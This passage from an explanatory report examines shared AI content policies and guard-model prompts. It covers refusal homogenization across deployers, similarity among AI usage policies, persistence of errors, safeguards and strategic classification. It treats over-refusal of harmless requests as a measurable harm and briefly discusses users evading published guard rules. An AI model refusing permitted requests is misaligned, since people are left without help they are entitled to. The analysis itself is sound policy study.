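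The researchers chose this design to separate homogenization from accuracy, so that a good average would not hide the people whom every system fails. But the ratio becomes unwieldy with many systems, reaching about 500 billion for ten shops that share the 5% rule. Anyone who uses it to compare AI policies should also report the percentage of harmless requests that every deployer refuses.

The experiments may also bear on local changes to a shared policy. For both images and text, training only a final layer on top of a shared model consistently produced more homogeneous outcomes than retraining the model itself. An adopter who changes one line of a shared policy may likewise keep most of its mistakes, though nobody seems to have tested this.

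### When a more accurate algorithm makes the total worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan identified a different harm from uniformity, which arises even though every participant chooses sensibly. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own evaluator, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking and is more accurate than either evaluator.

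Their theorem holds under two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice is still better on average than its second choice. The second is that a firm does better when the rival picking before it is less accurate, because that rival tends to leave better candidates behind. Under these conditions, however accurate the private evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm is better off adopting whatever the other does, even though the two hires would be better in total if both firms kept their own evaluators.

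The reason is that, with a shared algorithm, the second firm to choose doesn't get a fresh ranking of the candidates. A committee that needs two people and has just hired its first choice could take the second name on its list, or it could meet again the next day, rank everyone afresh and hire the highest-ranked person remaining. Under the first condition, meeting again gives a better result on average. Two firms that share an algorithm, like a committee that doesn't meet again, make both hires from the same ranking, so one mistake in it can spoil both.

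The theorem shows that a loss can occur but does not give its size. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a related hiring market where firms receive advice, and concludes that monoculture in that market does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, employers made the worst hires among the language-model options when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They made the best hires when each used a recent model from one of several companies, even though recent models make more similar mistakes. Accuracy and variety both helped, and greater accuracy could outweigh some loss of variety.

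Chatbots involve the same gap between private and collective interests, but this mechanism doesn't transfer directly, because a shop that refuses the parent takes nothing away from the next shop. Each shop gains by adopting a rule with fewer errors, but none has a reason to consider the harm to a parent who has nowhere else to go.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining several algorithms into one to keep some variety inside a single system, but they are unsure whether this is practical in hiring. A policy library could try it by publishing three independently written prompts for the same rule and letting the majority decide. If each prompt were wrong 5% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. However, every message would need three checks, and running all three prompts on the same guard model would make their errors more alike.

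### How alike written AI policies already are

Organizations' AI policies have begun to resemble each other without any shared files. Becker, Simon and Crum (*Policies in Parallel?*, 2025) collected 52 sets of guidelines for journalists' use of AI from 12 countries, mainly in Western Europe and North America. Of these, 47 called for openness about AI use and 44 required some form of human supervision. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had found little similarity among newsrooms' social-media guidelines.

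The guidelines also had gaps in common. Forty-eight had no mechanism to enforce the rules, and 47 did not mention dependence on technology companies. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a review of research, similarly finds newsroom policies poorly equipped to deal with subtle biases in other companies' tools. If newsrooms modeled their guidelines on one another's, they may have copied the omissions too.

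Becker and colleagues explain the resemblance with the sociological theory of institutional isomorphism. In this theory, organizations in the same field grow alike because of outside pressure such as laws, because they imitate respected peers when they are unsure what to do, and because their staff share training and professional networks. One of the researchers found in separate fieldwork that guidelines from the BBC and the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk had inspired others. But the study compared finished documents, so it can't show how they became alike. Its threshold is also fairly low, since an item counted as homogeneous if more than 60% of the guidelines (at least 32 of the 52) matched.

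AI developers' rules for their users are less uniform. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, found 127 different restrictions in the policies of 30 developers. All 30 banned illegal content, and 26 banned misinformation, but only seven explicitly banned content about weapons and only four banned content that promotes eating disorders. Anthropic listed 69 restrictions, while the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi listed six.

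Some pairs of developers scored above 0.9 out of 1 for similarity. Klyman calculated this score as the share of the 127 categories on which two policies matched, and counted it as a match when neither policy mentioned a category. Two very short policies therefore score high whatever they ban. The institute's policy has six restrictions and the company Together's has seven, so the two would score 0.90 even if they had no restrictions in common.

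The high scores also have other causes. BigScience and BigCode both drew on the standard bans in Responsible AI Licenses. Baidu and DeepSeek prohibit content that endangers national security or subverts state power, using wording taken directly from Chinese regulatory guidance. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports privacy clauses that AI providers appear to have borrowed from templates or from each other and lightly edited.

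Such convergence may be harmless or even welcome. More than 40 of the restrictions Klyman counted concern content that could be illegal, so lawyers working separately would probably include many of them. Journalists valued accuracy and openness long before they had AI guidelines. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Uncovering similarities in news organisations' AI guidelines*, by the researchers behind the newsroom study, says that early guidelines can serve as a model and lead to better practice across the industry.

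Shared mistakes can help distinguish borrowing from independent agreement. Many websites could separately decide to block AI crawlers, but they would be unlikely to all invent the same crawler name if no company used it. If two AI policies both ban help with underage drinking, they may have been written independently. If they also give the same wrong legal age or omit the same exception, one probably came from the other. The studies of newsrooms and developers recorded only which subjects each policy covered, so they could not detect shared mistakes.

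Organizations whose policies cover the same subjects can still make different decisions. *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (2025) found that software companies' policies had common elements, such as limits on what data staff may share with a chatbot, but the companies disagreed on whether staff could use chatbots to write code. Poudyal (2026), in *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, tested for such differences directly by applying the written rules of 20 Australian universities to the same 15 cases of student AI use.

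Of the 300 results, 40% were clear prohibitions, 32% were possible breaches, 9% were permissions with conditions, and 19% had no defensible answer. The universities differed most over students who openly used AI to reword their writing or to draft one paragraph. All 20 agreed when the assessment itself explicitly banned AI. The details are uncertain, because a second person who independently classified 75 of the results agreed with the first on only 57% of them. Some of the apparent variety may come from how people read the rules. This is another reason for an auditor measuring homogenization among AI deployments to send each of them the same cases instead of comparing their policies.

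### Old copies and instant faults

The damage from a mistake in a shared rule grows in proportion to how many deployments have it and for how long. Suppose 1,000 deployers adopt a rule with a mistake that somebody notices after 30 days and the maintainer corrects two days later, which is roughly the pattern in EasyList. If all of them subscribe to the rule, the mistake lasts for 32,000 deployment-days. If they copied it instead, and a quarter adopt the correction immediately while the rest keep the old text for a year, the total is about 282,000 deployment-days.

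On these invented but plausible numbers, copying prolongs the harm almost ninefold. They also suggest that a subscription service should focus on noticing mistakes sooner. Halving the time to notice the mistake would save 15,000 deployment-days, while making corrections instantaneous would save 2,000.

Some harms happen all at once. The computers that CrowdStrike's rule crashed could not fetch the correction, however quickly it came. Copying would have been safer than subscribing in that case, because adopters would have loaded the rule at different times and the later ones would have heard about the crashes. In an AI policy, a slightly overcautious rule about alcohol does harm that builds up day by day, so subscribers are better off. A rule that could stop an agent from working at all, or open a payment system to anyone, is closer to the CrowdStrike case, so adopters should test each new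 version before it takes effect.

### Which safeguards worked

The record supports five common safeguards to very different degrees.

| Safeguard | Best evidence from the cases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals and error reports | EasyList's editors corrected reported errors within about 2.5 days on average | Someone must notice the error and trace it to the list |
| Recorded reasons | A Mastodon maintainer found and withdrew a mistaken accusation | Publishing the evidence can expose people to harassment |
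| Staged release | CrowdStrike introduced it after the 2024 crash | It can miss faults that take weeks to appear |
| Expiry dates | EasyList exceptions without them stayed open to abuse for years | A useful rule may lapse |
| Local override | One maintainer's own review kept another's personal blocks off his list | Few adopters make changes, and some guard models ignore them |

Appeals have the strongest supporting evidence, with thousands of documented corrections. But they do little about rules that allow too much, and they fail if the person affected can't see the cause, as with a journalist whose footage is removed because it matches a secret hash.

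The evidence for recording the reasons behind rules comes from a few episodes, but recorded reasons also make other safeguards work better. Someone making an appeal needs a stated reason to dispute, and an adopter considering an override needs to know what the rule was for.

The evidence for staged release and expiry dates is indirect. CrowdStrike's crash shows what can happen without staged release, but nobody has compared the company's failure rate before and after it adopted the practice. The cases support expiry dates only by showing that old exceptions and addresses caused trouble. Expiry dates suit exceptions and names better than bans, because the normal rule applies again when an exception expires, while letting a ban expire removes protection without warning. When a ban reaches its expiry date, the software could flag it for human review and keep enforcing it in the meantime.

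In the ten-shop illustration, local override reduces uniformity, cutting the rate of refusal by all ten shops from 2% to 0.06%. In practice it was the least dependable safeguard, because it requires work that most adopters chose a shared rule to avoid. It worked where a knowledgeable maintainer reviewed entries by hand. Maintainers could make overriding easier by marking the few places where adopters are most likely to need a different rule, such as the legal age or the medical exceptions, and supplying a pair of test cases for each.

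### Whether to publish the rules

Security engineers have a standard argument against relying on secret rules. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Modern encryption follows this principle. The method is public, experts look for faults in it, and only the key, a long random number, is secret. If an adversary learns the key, the owner replaces it and keeps the method.

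A rule about content has no equivalent of a cryptographic key. Someone who has the alcohol prompt and the guard model that applies it can predict the verdict. A deployer could keep the exact threshold secret, but an adversary can estimate it by trying different messages. The deployer also can't replace the threshold with a random new one, as they could with a key, because every change alters which harmless messages it blocks. Kerckhoffs's principle is still a reason to let outsiders inspect the rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the rules will work once adversaries know them.

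Economists and computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury chooses a rule, and the Contestant, who knows it, can alter his input at a cost before the Jury sees it. He does so if the better result is worth more to him than the cost. The Jury wants its decisions to be right for the original input.

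Suppose a marketplace accepts sellers with a reliability score of at least 50. Acceptance is worth 10 pounds to a seller, and faking each extra point costs 1 pound, so sellers with true scores between 40 and 50 will fake a 50. If the marketplace raises the threshold to 60, sellers with true scores below 50 can no longer profitably reach it. The marketplace then accepts the sellers it wants, but those with true scores between 50 and 60 must pay to fake a 60.

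How safe it is to publish a rule depends largely on how hard it is to fake the facts the rule checks. A teenager can reword a message in seconds, so a rule strict enough to defeat every pretext would also refuse many cooks and parents. But an adult account that a shop has confirmed with an identity document is hard to fake, so a policy engine can rely on it with little risk even if everyone can read the rule.

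Hiding the rule can even backfire, because people who can't see it still try to work it out and may change their behaviour in ways its designer did not expect. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the "price of opacity" as the difference in error between a hidden rule and a public one, when the designer has built both to withstand gaming. They identify conditions under which hiding the rule increases errors, and recommend publishing it in those cases.

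*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies rules that change over time, where people who can't see the current version react to a weighted average of earlier ones. Hiding the rule can multiply the worst-case limit on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ reflects how much older versions still influence people. With γ at 0.9, the limit is ten times higher, though actual mistakes could increase much less. The paper also shows that some of the advantage of openness depends on how people choose between equally good options, and disappears if they always pick the one that is worst for the decision-maker.

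These results support publication only for designers who have planned for gaming and know roughly how much effort it takes. Few people who write AI policies meet those conditions. Uniformity makes the problem worse, because a way of gaming one rule works wherever that rule applies. Hedden and Raghavan cite a model in which gaming is most effective when people have a single evaluation to target. They add that people can still game a varied system by concentrating on one firm's test, as the teenager does when he looks for the most careless shop.

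Publishing a rule is worthwhile if outsiders help correct more harm than the extra evasion causes. Nobody has measured both for an AI policy. EasyList's record somewhat favors publication, because strangers and newcomers reported more than half of its false positives, while many advertisers never adapted to rules they could read. But a missed ad does little harm. A single evasion of a rule against helping to build a weapon could do far more damage than hundreds of wrongful refusals, so that rule's maintainer has a much stronger reason to keep it secret. Even then, secrecy gives limited protection, because users can get around the safeguards that enforce developers' policies in many ways, as Klyman notes.

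A common compromise is to publish the rules but keep the details of detection secret. The public would learn what a chatbot may not do, why, and how to appeal. The deployer would not reveal which guard model it uses, the model's threshold or some of the test messages, much as operators of email blocklists may hide their spam traps. An adversary must then experiment on the live service, where the deployer can limit attempts and notice suspicious patterns.

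The compromise is easiest to apply when the norm and the detector are separate. In a guard-model prompt they are the same text, so a deployer would need to write a public version and a private one. Outsiders who saw only the public version could not tell whether the two matched, so an independent auditor would have to compare them.

Keeping detectors secret also conflicts with sharing them, because a prompt that thousands of shops load will not stay secret for long. The small deployers who most need a ready-made prompt would have to use one that adversaries can probably read, or join a vetted group that shares prompts only among its members. Even with a public prompt, each shop can choose its own threshold and keep its test messages private, which gives adversaries a little less information and makes the shops' mistakes slightly less alike.
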